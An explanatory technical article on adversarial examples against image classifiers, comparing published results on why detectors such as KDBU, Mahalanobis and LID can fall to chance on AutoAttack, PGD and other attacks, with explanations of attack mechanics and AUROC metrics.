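# Why detectors of adversarial examples can fall to chance on strong attacks such as AutoAttack

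## Adversarial examples, detectors and the attacks used to test them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. In the standard case, a neural network labels a photograph correctly, an attacker shifts the pixel values by amounts a person can hardly see, and the network then gives the photograph a different label, often with high confidence. An adversarial-example detector is a rule or a second model that scores every input and rejects those that look adversarial. Researchers have published many detectors since 2017, often with near-perfect results on attacks they chose themselves, but a good share of these detectors do no better than chance on other attacks. Tests with AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that run in a fixed order with preset parameters, often reveal this failure.

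*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced AutoAttack, gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. The classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. If it correctly puts an input x in class c, then a second input x′ is an adversarial example for x when the classifier puts x′ in a different class, the distance between x and x′ is at most ε, and x′ is a valid input. An image is valid if every pixel value lies between 0 and 1.

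The number ε is the perturbation budget. Under the ℓ∞ distance it caps the change to each pixel value, and under the ℓ2 distance it caps the Euclidean length of the whole change. Much of the work on detectors uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Each of the 3,072 values in a picture can then change by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. If every value changes by the full 8/255, the Euclidean length of the change is about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that is also common for CIFAR-10.

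The definition does not require an attack to evade a detector. An attack can satisfy it and still leave traces that a simple rule would pick up, and designers of detectors rely on this.

### Rejecting instead of correcting

A more ambitious defence than detection is to make the classifier label adversarial examples correctly. The main way to do this is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and trains it on the results. This makes the model more robust but tends to lower its accuracy on clean pictures. Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, trained a WideResNet-28-10 network on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and reached 94% accuracy. Croce and Hein tested a network of the same type that Carmon and colleagues had hardened this way, using extra training data. It classified 89.69% of clean pictures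 correctly, and 59.53% under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Newer models do somewhat better, but AutoAttack still often succeeds against them. Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less is More?* (July 2025), ran it at the same budget on three state-of-the-art robust classifiers, and the attack succeeded 32% to 42% of the time.

Lorenz and colleagues also thought adversarial training required too much computation for ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs. This overstates the difficulty, since Croce and Hein tested a robust ImageNet classifier, but that classifier was only 63.4% accurate on clean pictures and 27.6% under attack, with perturbations limited to half the usual size.

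*Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System* (Long, Lin and Yang, 2024) attributes the popularity of detection to the fact that it leaves the classifier unchanged and so keeps its original performance, whereas adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. The system as a whole can still lose clean accuracy, however, because the detector may reject clean images that the classifier would have labelled correctly. If a detector rejects 5% of clean images, it lowers the clean accuracy of the 94% network by about as much as adversarial training lowered that of its hardened counterpart.

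### What detectors measure

The easiest signal to obtain is the classifier's own output. *Learning to Detect Adversarial Examples Based on Class Scores* (2021), for instance, feeds only the class scores to a support vector machine, a standard method for drawing a boundary between two groups of points, and describes this as a simple and effective measure. Other designs estimate uncertainty by running the network several times with small random variations inside it and recording how much the output changes. Both approaches rely on the guess that the classifier is less certain on adversarial inputs, or at least uncertain in an unusual way.

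Other detectors use the network's features, the long list of numbers that each layer computes from a picture. They can check whether a new picture's features lie near those of the training pictures. The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class, with its own centre and a measure of spread, and scores a picture by its distance from the nearest distribution. Ma and colleagues' detector, LID (local intrinsic dimensionality), uses the distances to a picture's nearest neighbours to estimate how many dimensions the data fill around it. Many papers use both detectors as baselines. Long and colleagues argue that such methods fit the data they have seen too closely and generalise badly.

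A detector can also ignore the classifier and examine only the image. Lorenz and colleagues apply a Fourier transform to each colour channel, which splits the image into coarse and fine patterns, and train a simple classifier on the strengths of those patterns alone. They had noticed that AutoAttack's changes look randomly placed in the image but produce strong signals concentrated at certain frequencies. *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?* (2020) includes another image-based method among its six baselines. This method uses PixelCNN, a network that models natural images pixel by pixel, and a statistical test of whether a new image fits that model.

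A fourth family of detectors alters the input and measures what changes. Feature squeezing, by Xu and colleagues, lowers a picture's colour depth or smooths it, and flags the picture if the classifier's output changes a lot. The detector of Long and colleagues works in rounds. In each round it computes the gradient of the classifier's loss, blanks out the roughly 3% of pixel positions where that gradient is lowest, fills the gaps with an inpainting model, and records how far the picture and the class scores have drifted from the originals. Adversarial pictures should drift further than clean ones, which should stay close to where they started.

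The last option is to train a second network on attack examples so that it learns its own signal. Moitra, Kim and Panda (2022) do this in *Adversarial Detection without Model Information*, using a small network that has no access to the classifier it protects. They train it on equal numbers of clean and adversarial pictures so that the average size of its activations, which they call energy, differs between the two groups. They then set a threshold at a percentile of the energies of 200 clean pictures and reject any picture whose energy is above it.

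The families overlap, and detectors can also be divided by the data they need for training. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021), a survey with experiments, cites earlier reviews that separate supervised detectors, which are trained on adversarial examples, from unsupervised ones, which need only clean data. The Fourier detector, for example, uses image statistics and is also supervised. This division probably matters more for judging a detector than the choice of signal, because a supervised detector may have learned features specific to one attack.

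### What an attack needs and where it stops

Most attacks use the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the input. The loss measures how wrong the classifier is, and the gradient gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change would make it more wrong. The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, takes a single step of full size along it:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ℓ(x, y))

Here ℓ is the loss and y is the correct label. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes many smaller steps, usually from a random starting point within the budget, and moves the result back inside the budget after any step that leaves it. PGD is designed to maximize the loss, so it need not stop once the label has changed. If it continues, it tends to use most of the budget and end well inside the wrong class.

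Minimal-norm attacks have the opposite aim, the smallest change that alters the label. The Carlini-Wagner attack, as Aldahdooh and colleagues present it, minimises

‖δ‖ + c · g(x′), with g(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of z(i) − z(t), −κ )

where δ is the change, t is the wrong class the attacker wants, z(i) is the raw score (the logit) of class i, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The term g falls as the target class catches up with its strongest rival, and stops falling once the target leads by κ. With κ = 0 the attacker gains nothing by going beyond the decision boundary, the surface on which the classifier switches from one label to another. With a larger κ the attack continues until it has a margin. Two papers can therefore both report "Carlini-Wagner" and mean quite different inputs.

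DeepFool approximates the shortest path from an input to the classifier's decision boundary. For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b, with its boundary at f(x) = 0, the shortest step to the boundary is δ = −f(x)·w/‖w‖². Real networks are not linear, so DeepFool uses a linear approximation near the current point, takes the step, and repeats until the label flips. The resulting adversarial example is close to the boundary.

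This difference in stopping points can determine whether a detector works. *ADDMU* (2022) shows this for text classifiers, where the usual attacks stop as soon as the prediction changes. On adversarial examples generated farther from the decision boundary, two competitive detectors, RDE and DIST, scored worse than random guessing. They had been identifying inputs near the boundary, which had worked well because the usual attacks left their adversarial examples there.

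Some attackers cannot compute gradients and can only query the classifier. If each query returns the score of every class, the attack is score-based. The best-known example is *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), which starts by adding vertical stripes that change every value by +ε or −ε. It then repeatedly changes the colours of a randomly placed square, and keeps each change that narrows the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. The squares shrink over time, and the search stops at the first success. Because the perturbation is close to the maximum allowed size from the first step, the resulting image can be far from the original but only just over the decision boundary, which is unlikely with PGD or DeepFool.

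Decision-based attacks need the least access to the classifier, since the attacker sees only the predicted label. *Decision-based attacks*, a page in the documentation for the Foolbox attack library, lists Boundary Attack as one of them. It starts from an input the classifier already gets wrong, such as random noise, and combines small random moves along the boundary with small moves towards the original picture, undoing any move that restores the correct label. HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, uses its queries more efficiently. At a point on the boundary, it tries many tiny random changes, notes which ones keep the wrong label, and averages the results to estimate the direction that leads away from the correct class. It steps in that direction, then searches back along the line to the original picture until it reaches the boundary again. Both attacks end at the boundary, and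 more queries bring the resulting picture closer to the original.

### AutoAttack step by step

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because researchers kept testing their defences with badly tuned attacks. It has no parameters for the user to set. On all but one of the 49 deterministic models Croce and Hein tested, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported.

AutoAttack begins with APGD, a version of PGD with momentum and an automatic step size, run on the cross-entropy loss. This loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives the correct class, so raising the loss pushes p towards zero. The first step has length 2ε. At fixed checkpoints (iterations 22, 41, 57, 70 and a few later ones in a run of 100), APGD halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint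 and the step was not halved there. After halving the step, it resumes from the point with the highest loss so far.

When p is almost exactly 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all logits by a large constant can cause this without changing any decision.

The second attack therefore runs APGD on the difference-of-logits ratio, DLR, and aims at one wrong class at a time. Write z(y) for the logit of the correct class, z(t) for that of the target class, and z₁ ≥ z₂ ≥ z₃ ≥ z₄ for the four largest logits. The loss is

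targeted DLR = − ( z(y) − z(t) ) / ( z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2 )

Suppose the four largest logits are 8, 5, 2 and 1, with 8 for the correct class and 5 for the target. The loss is −3/6.5, or about −0.46. Multiplying every logit by ten doesn't change the loss, but it raises p, the correct class's probability, from about 0.95 to a number that rounds to 1 in single precision. The loss turns positive when the target's logit exceeds the correct class's. AutoAttack runs 100 iterations for each of nine targets, the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes.

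The third attack is a targeted version of FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) presents FAB as an improved DeepFool. DeepFool looks for the boundary quickly but does nothing to stay near the original picture. Both attacks approximate the boundary by a flat surface, but FAB projects both the current point and the original picture onto it, then moves to a weighted average of the two projections. Whenever the label flips, FAB moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues. At the end, it makes three more attempts to reduce the change to the picture.

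Square comes last, with a single run of up to 5,000 queries.

FAB computes the gradients of the logits at every iteration, and Croce and Hein call it a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker has full access to the network. APGD also uses gradients, as do all four parts of AutoAttack except Square. Some papers on detection misclassify FAB. Moitra and colleagues list it as a decision-based attack, and also describe APGD and AutoAttack as score-based attacks that need no input gradients. If FAB is the only "decision-based" attack in a paper's results, those results provide no evidence about Boundary Attack or HopSkipJump.

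The attacks also differ in which point they return. In the AutoAttack paper's pseudocode, APGD returns the point with the highest loss it has found. In Torchattacks, a Python library, APGD runs through all its steps and by default returns the last point that the classifier got wrong. The library's targeted version also keeps the last misclassified point. The two rules often give similar images, since the loss mostly rises and neither rule stops the attack at its first success. Torchattacks also runs APGD for 10 steps by default, against AutoAttack's 100, which may matter more. FAB returns the closest misclassified point it has found. This point is so near the decision boundary that a slight variation in a classifier with a random component would be enough to undo the attack, so Croce and Hein left FAB out when they tested such classifiers. Square returns the first misclassified point it finds.

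### Why an AutoAttack score is mostly an APGD score

In AutoAttack's standard mode, the four attacks receive different sets of pictures. Pictures that the classifier already mislabels are removed first. In one public run, the *eval log* lists an initial accuracy of 93.27% and shows the first attack processing 37 batches of up to 256 pictures, just enough for the 9,327 of 10,000 that the classifier got right. According to Melis and colleagues, each later attack receives only the pictures on which all earlier attacks failed.

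Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test pictures right. The first attack, APGD with cross-entropy, reduces this to 600, and all four attacks together reduce it to 569. Of the 331 resulting adversarial examples, 300, or about 91%, come from the first attack. The share was similar for the hardened network of Carmon and colleagues. Its accuracy fell from 89.69% to 61.74% after the first attack and to 59.53% after all four, so about 93% of the examples came from the first attack.

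The later attacks often add very little to the success rate. Melis and colleagues recorded the success rate after each attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Three of their four classifiers were robust. The fourth relied on obfuscated gradients, which mislead an attack even though adversarial examples exist.

| Attacks run so far | WideResNet-28-10 | PreActResNet-18 | XCiT-L12 | Sparse ResNet-18 (obfuscated gradients) |
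|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% | 64.3% |
| + targeted APGD | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.8% | 75.6% |
| + targeted FAB | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 75.6% |
| + Square | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 86.5% |

FAB added one picture in one column and none in the others. Square mattered only for the classifier with obfuscated gradients, where it added 109 pictures.

The imbalance is even greater when the classifier is undefended, as it usually is in detector papers. Lorenz and colleagues measured a 100% success rate for AutoAttack against their standard CIFAR-10 network. On a network like that, the first attack, APGD, normally succeeds on nearly every image by itself, so the "AutoAttack" test set consists almost entirely of APGD examples.

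AutoAttack's individual mode runs each attack on all the pictures, which can show weaknesses that a standard-mode score hides. Lorenz and colleagues report detection as F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial and the share of adversarial inputs that are flagged. Their image-only Fourier detector reached an F1 of 98.2 on CIFAR-10 in standard mode. In individual mode, it scored 94 on APGD with cross-entropy, 91 on targeted APGD, 60 on FAB and 64 on Square. The two tests used different simple classifiers on top of the Fourier features, so the 98.2 is not strictly comparable with the other scores. A rule that flags everything gets an F1 of about 67 on a test with equal numbers of clean and adversarial pictures.

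### AUROC and the other measures

AUROC is the most common metric in this literature. It is the share of all possible pairs of one adversarial and one clean input in which the adversarial input has the higher detection score, with ties counted as half. For example, if three clean pictures score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three adversarial ones score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the adversarial pictures score higher than one, two and three clean pictures respectively. That makes six of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

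The detector also needs a threshold, and it rejects any input that scores above it. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs it rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it rejects. In the example, a threshold of 0.4 catches two of the three adversarial pictures and wrongly rejects one of the three clean ones. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from high to low, and AUROC is the area under this curve. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including those that nobody would use because they reject half of all clean inputs. The true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, for example 5%, is closer to what a user would experience.

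An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score clean inputs higher than adversarial ones. At 0.1, the clean input has the higher score in nine out of ten pairs of one clean and one adversarial input, so the score does separate the two classes, but in the wrong direction. Reversing the sign of the score would raise the AUROC to 0.9 on that attack. But the defender does not know in advance which attack will come, and the same change would lower the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.05 on an attack that the detector used to catch.

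AUROC also ignores whether the attack fooled the classifier. Lorenz and colleagues multiply the attack's success rate by the share of adversarial inputs that the detector misses, which gives the fraction of all test images that are successfully attacked and accepted. Moitra and colleagues count the adversarial inputs that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts, alongside the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets right and the detector accepts. Such measures evaluate the classifier and detector together, so they also show the effect of false alarms.

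### Static and adaptive attacks

The attacks above all target the classifier. Unmodified, they are static with respect to a detector, meaning that the attacker does not know the detector exists or ignores it. An adaptive attacker knows the detector and designs the attack to fool both the detector and the classifier, for instance by adding the detector's score to the objective the attack minimises. Aldahdooh and colleagues call these two attackers zero-knowledge and perfect-knowledge adversaries, and describe a limited-knowledge adversary in between, who knows the type of detector but not its architecture or training data.

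Papers use the terms "white-box" and "grey-box" differently. Aldahdooh and colleagues define a grey-box attacker as one who has the classifier's training data but doesn't know its architecture. In *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games* (2020), a grey-box attacker doesn't know how the detector works, and the white-box test is the adaptive one. Lorenz and colleagues call one of their detectors "white-box" because it reads the classifier's internal features, so their term doesn't describe the attacker. AutoAttack is mostly white-box towards the classifier and does not adapt to any detector.

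A static test favours the defender because the attacker does not try to evade the detector. *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?* admits of its own grey-box test that "the enemies are exposed and we are in a shelter". A good score on such a test shows only that the detector catches attackers who are not trying to avoid it. A score near chance is more informative, because it shows that the detector fails even when the attacker makes no attempt to evade it.

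## Reading the reported scores: where detectors fall to chance and where they do not

In the published scores, several detectors that fail on AutoAttack fail just as badly on ordinary gradient attacks such as PGD. Another detects AutoAttack moderately well but drops to chance on FAB, and for some detectors AutoAttack is one of the easiest attacks to catch. The scores therefore mostly don't show detectors handling PGD and dropping to chance on AutoAttack.

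### Eight detectors trained on FGSM

Long and colleagues ran the most useful comparison, because they tested eight detectors against the same attacks on the same classifier, a VGG19 network for CIFAR-10. The ℓ∞ attacks had a budget of 8/255, and most other settings were the Torchattacks defaults. They kept only pictures that the classifier got right before the attack and wrong after it, and they added copies with random noise, which a detector should accept. Each detector reduced a picture to one or more numbers, and a logistic regression (a simple model that takes a weighted sum of the numbers) learned from FGSM examples alone which values indicate an adversarial picture.

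Four of the eight are feature squeezing, LID, the Mahalanobis detector and the Dynamically Stable System, which is Long and colleagues' own detector based on blanking out and repainting pixels. The others work as follows:

- KDBU measures how densely the features of training pictures lie around those of the new picture. It adds an uncertainty estimate from repeated runs with some of the network's units switched off at random.
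- JTLA runs statistical tests on the features of several layers and combines the results.
- LiBRe gives the classifier a Bayesian component and uses the uncertainty that this produces.
- EPS, the expected perturbation score, uses a diffusion model (a type of image generator) to produce varied versions of the picture before scoring it.

The table gives AUROC. The detectors trained on FGSM in every column except the last, where they trained on AutoAttack examples.

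| Detector | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | Square | AutoAttack, trained on AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Dynamically Stable System | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| LID | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| EPS | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
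| JTLA | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| LiBRe | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| KDBU | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

JTLA and LiBRe are at chance on AutoAttack, and Mahalanobis and KDBU are well below chance. All four do about as badly on PGD, so a plain PGD test would have exposed the same weakness. For every detector in the table, the PGD and AutoAttack scores differ by less than 0.08, as one would expect if nearly all the AutoAttack examples against an undefended classifier come from APGD.

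The same four detectors score between 0.76 and 0.89 on Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. People usually consider these attacks harder to detect because they change the image less. EPS shows the opposite pattern, scoring 0.84 on AutoAttack and at chance or worse on DeepFool and Square.

The Mahalanobis detector has an AUROC of 0.95 on FGSM but only 0.30 on PGD, although the two attacks differ mainly in the number of steps. Testing a detector only on FGSM therefore gives little evidence of how well it detects other gradient attacks.

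Averages over attacks can hide these differences. KDBU scores around 0.86 on three of the five attacks it did not train on and below 0.1 on the other two, but its mean of 0.54 makes it look as if it never works. JTLA has three good scores and two at chance, which average to 0.73, the score of a mediocre detector.

### When the detector trains on AutoAttack

The last column of the table shows which detectors lacked a signal and which had learned to use it wrongly. KDBU rises from 0.07 to 0.94. Reversing the sign of its FGSM-trained score would have given 0.93, so nearly all the information was already there. Mahalanobis rises from 0.30 to 0.95, while a reversal would have given only 0.70, so its regression must also have weighted the features better.

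EPS, by contrast, scores 0.84 on AutoAttack whichever attack it is trained on. On DeepFool it scores 0.4164 after training on FGSM and 0.5836 after training on DeepFool, which add up to exactly 1. Presumably the regression's only input is a single number from EPS, so training only determines whether high or low values count as adversarial.

JTLA and LiBRe gain little from training on AutoAttack and reach only 0.59 and 0.65. On this classifier, their signals barely distinguish AutoAttack pictures from normal ones, so more training examples would probably not help much. Long and colleagues found that LiBRe scored only 0.53 with the same type of classifier on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. But it reached 0.94 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, so its weakness depends on more than the detector itself.

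The MNIST results partly fit the simple guess that stronger attacks are harder to detect. KDBU scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on the other five attacks, including PGD, but 0.77 on AutoAttack. JTLA fell from 0.97 on PGD to 0.82 on AutoAttack. Both drops are substantial, but the scores are still well above chance. Feature squeezing improved from 0.81 on PGD to 0.97 on AutoAttack.

### A detector that fails on FAB

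Moitra and colleagues trained their small stand-alone network on CIFAR-100 images and on PGD examples computed on a ResNet-18 with a budget of 8/255, then used it to protect a VGG19. For attacks computed on a third network, MobileNet-v2, they report an AUROC of 0.98 on FGSM, 0.97 on PGD, 0.79 on AutoAttack and 0.5 on FAB. The scores hardly change when they compute the attacks on the VGG19 itself, which makes sense for a detector that does not use the classifier.

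Moitra and colleagues report that 99% of FAB pictures aimed at the VGG19 fooled it without the detector, and 92% still fooled it and passed the detector once it was added. For AutoAttack, the rate fell from 100% to 39%. They attribute the FAB result to the size of the change, which is so small that it hardly affects the energy their network measures. Size explains the gap between PGD and AutoAttack less easily, because the detector scored 0.97 on PGD even though that test used a budget of only 4/255.

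These AUROC figures probably aren't ordinary ones. An AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, yet Moitra and colleagues plot theirs against the threshold percentile and it changes. That would happen if they computed it after turning every score into a yes or no. The area then reduces to

(true positive rate + 1 − false positive rate) / 2

The detector lowers accuracy on clean pictures from 59% to 56%, which means it rejects about 5% of those that the classifier gets right. If it catches every adversarial picture, the formula gives 0.975, close to the highest reported score of 0.98. For AutoAttack on the VGG19, it catches 61%, which gives 0.78 against a reported 0.80. For FAB, it catches about 7%, which gives 0.51 against a reported 0.5. The fit is worse for the ℓ2 version of PGD, where the formula gives 0.88 against a reported 0.98. It would be unwise to compare the paper's 0.79 with a 0.79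 from another paper, because an area over all thresholds could well be higher.

The abstract reports an AUROC above 0.9 on gradient, score-based and noise attacks, but in the main results the detector scores only 0.78 to 0.80 on the attacks the paper classes as score-based (Square, APGD and AutoAttack). The next set of results omits FAB, on the grounds that the detector is already known to miss it. A reader who looked only at the later comparison with other detectors would see no score below 0.96 for this one, because that comparison uses only FGSM and PGD.

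Moitra and colleagues also count Gaussian noise as an attack, and the detector scores 0.98 on it. Long and colleagues include noisy pictures among the normal inputs, so flagging noise would count as a false alarm in their experiment. Rejecting the noise that Moitra and colleagues used is defensible, because it made the classifier wrong 77% of the time. But a detector that responds to any noise would score very well under their protocol and poorly under Long and colleagues'.

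### Detection rates in the 2021 review

Aldahdooh and colleagues tested eight detectors on four datasets. They report true and false positive rates for attacks including PGD and HopSkipJump, but not AutoAttack. At a single threshold, a detector is at chance when the two rates are equal.

Feature squeezing, LID and KDBU appear again. Of the other five, NSS computes 18 statistics of natural images and trains on PGD examples. MagNet compresses and rebuilds the picture and flags large reconstruction errors. DNR trains extra classifiers on several layers and rejects pictures on which their combined confidence is low. SFAD is similar but adds tests for uncertainty and disagreement. NIC checks whether the network's activations at each layer fit the patterns of clean pictures.

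The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 pictures that each detector rejected. PGD had a budget of 8/255.

| Detector | PGD | PGD from a surrogate | DeepFool | HopSkipJump | Clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 100 | not tested | 85 | 68 | 10.1 |
| LID | 94 | 3 | 64 | 88 | 1.8–11.2 |
| KDBU | 92 | 2 | 54 | 28 | 1.0–7.2 |
| NSS | 57 | 51 | 50 | 21 | 6.6 |
| SFAD | 29 | 26 | 90 | 96 | 10.9 |
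| DNR | 11 | 17 | 30 | 39 | 10.0 |
| Feature squeezing | 8 | 46 | 39 | 84 | 5.1 |
| MagNet | 0.6 | 0.4 | 57 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

MagNet and DNR are already at chance on PGD, and feature squeezing is not far above chance. SFAD catches 96% of pictures from HopSkipJump, a decision-based attack, but only 29% of PGD pictures. KDBU has the opposite weakness, catching 92% of PGD pictures but only 28% of HopSkipJump pictures.

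The second column is the most striking. LID and KDBU were trained on adversarial examples from the attack used in the test, and they caught more than nine in ten PGD pictures. Aldahdooh and colleagues then ran PGD with the same budget on a surrogate, a second classifier that differed only by one added dropout layer. LID's detection rate fell from 94% to 3% and KDBU's from 92% to 2%, close to the rates at which they reject clean pictures. These detectors evidently respond differently to pictures made with different networks' gradients, even when the pictures all fool the classifier.

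The two papers' results for feature squeezing are hard to reconcile. Long and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.94 on PGD after training on FGSM, while Aldahdooh and colleagues find that it catches 8% of PGD pictures. At twice the perturbation budget, it catches 0.2% of them while rejecting 5% of clean pictures, so squeezing these adversarial pictures must change the classifier's output unusually little. Aldahdooh and colleagues' version flags only large changes in the output. Long and colleagues' regression can learn to flag unusually small ones, which might explain the 0.98 they report after training on PGD itself but explains the 0.94 less well. Differences in the classifier or the squeezing settings may also matter, but the published numbers are not enough to determine the cause.

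Aldahdooh and colleagues conclude that most detectors are not robust to attacks they were not built for, and their numbers support this. The surrogate results suggest that an attack can be new to a detector even when its name and settings are familiar.

### Detectors that catch static AutoAttack

A detector trained on AutoAttack often recognises it almost perfectly, as Lorenz and colleagues found using image frequencies alone. *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) treats the outputs of a classifier's successive layers as the words of a sentence and passes them to a network designed to classify text. This detector scored at least 0.997 on AutoAttack with two classifiers and three datasets. Even a version that used only the input picture scored above 0.998 on AutoAttack, compared with 0.80 on DeepFool for CIFAR-100.

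The older detectors in the same comparison, which Wang and colleagues tuned separately for each attack, show a similar gap. With a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, LID scored 0.95 on AutoAttack and 0.61 on DeepFool, while Mahalanobis scored 0.89 and 0.66, respectively. Testing these two detectors on AutoAttack alone would overstate how well they work.

A detector can score high without being trained on attacks. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) use only clean pictures that the defender trusts in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They make about 2,000 copies of the classifier, each with slightly different weights, and record every copy's loss on each picture. Since the correct label of a new picture is unknown, they measure its loss against the label that the original classifier gave it. If the classifier handles the new picture in the usual way, the loss on it should rise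 and fall from copy to copy together with the losses on trusted pictures. This correlation should be weaker for an adversarial picture.

On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, Keenan and colleagues' detector reached an AUROC of 0.972 on AutoAttack and 0.982 on PGD, but only 0.880 on FGSM and 0.888 on Square. FGSM, a one-step attack, was therefore harder to detect than AutoAttack, supposedly the strongest of the four. Keenan and colleagues call their results on adversarial images preliminary. The scores come from an offline version that sees all test images together, maps them according to their correlations, and measures how far each one lies from its ten nearest trusted neighbours. The researchers think this works partly because abnormal inputs resemble one another and form clusters, which a service that checks uploads one at a time couldn't rely on. The method is also slow, taking about 0.12 seconds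 per small image on a high-end graphics processor.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, protect a different sort of classifier, CLIP. This model measures how well a picture matches a piece of text, so it can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a ship". The detector compares the picture with 70 other phrases about animals, vehicles, food and so on. It summarises the similarities, and how they change when the picture is slightly shifted or blurred, in 43 numbers. A small network then uses these numbers to classify the picture as adversarial or not.

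After training on PGD alone, this detector scored between 0.92 and 0.998 on AutoAttack across three datasets and three versions of the model. The 0.998 is from Tiny-ImageNet, where Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran a 20-step fallback instead of the standard AutoAttack procedure. On the other two datasets, where they ran the standard procedure, the detector scored between 0.93 and 0.985.

AutoAttack was not a very demanding static test for these models. The paper's own baseline, which uses only the highest class probability, scored 0.94 to 0.95 on it for CIFAR-10, and the new detector scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher. With one version of the model on Tiny-ImageNet, the baseline scored higher than the detector, 0.97 to 0.92. The new detector's advantage is much clearer on Carlini-Wagner, where the baseline scored only 0.66 to 0.73 on CIFAR-10 and the detector, again trained on PGD, scored 0.90 to 0.97.

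### What one AutoAttack score supports

Static AutoAttack scores in these papers run from 0.07 to above 0.97, so we can predict little about a detector's performance from the attack's name. The score depends on how the attacked images differ from clean ones in the features the detector measures, and on what the detector has learned to expect. On the same classifier, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.95 after training on AutoAttack and 0.30 after training on FGSM. Unless a paper makes clear which attack supplied the training examples, the reader can't tell which of these situations its score describes. The network used to compute the attack also matters, as the effect of a single dropout layer on LID shows.

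With an undefended classifier, a high score mainly shows that the detector can detect images made by APGD. It gives little reason to expect that the detector will also detect images made by DeepFool or FAB, so those attacks need separate results.

A score near chance on AutoAttack doesn't establish that the attack is especially good at evading detectors. Comparing it with the PGD score usually helps, because if that is just as low, the AutoAttack result adds nothing new. But one score doesn't always predict the other. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test with a ResNet-34, PNDetector, a network trained on clean pictures and their negatives, scored 0.13 on PGD and 0.70 on AutoAttack at the same budget of 8/255.

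A detector with a high AUROC can also miss many adversarial pictures. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested their full detector and reduced versions of it on PGD. At a 5% false positive rate, the simplest version, with an AUROC of 0.947, missed 26% of the adversarial pictures. The full version, with an AUROC of 0.987, missed 7%.

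## When adversarial inputs look more certain than clean ones

Many detectors rely on a classifier being less confident about an adversarial picture than about a clean one. This is reasonable for attacks that stop as soon as the label changes. PGD and APGD usually continue after that, and they can leave the classifier more confident in a wrong label than it is in the right label on almost any clean picture. A detector that flags low confidence then ranks the adversarial pictures as the most normal in the test, and its AUROC falls towards 0. This may well be why KDBU had an AUROC of 0.07 on AutoAttack.

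### Past the decision boundary

A classifier turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σⱼ exp(z(j))

The classifier's confidence is the largest of these probabilities. At the decision boundary, the correct class and the wrong class have equal logits and therefore equal probabilities, so the confidence can't exceed 0.5. If the classifier is fairly sure of most clean pictures, an attack that stops just beyond the boundary produces pictures with unusually low confidence.

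PGD and the first attack in AutoAttack maximise the cross-entropy loss, which in terms of logits is

−log p(y) = log Σⱼ exp(z(j)) − z(y)

where y is the correct class. If two classes share nearly all the probability, this loss is about 0.69 at the boundary between them. It has no upper limit, so an attack with budget left can keep raising it.

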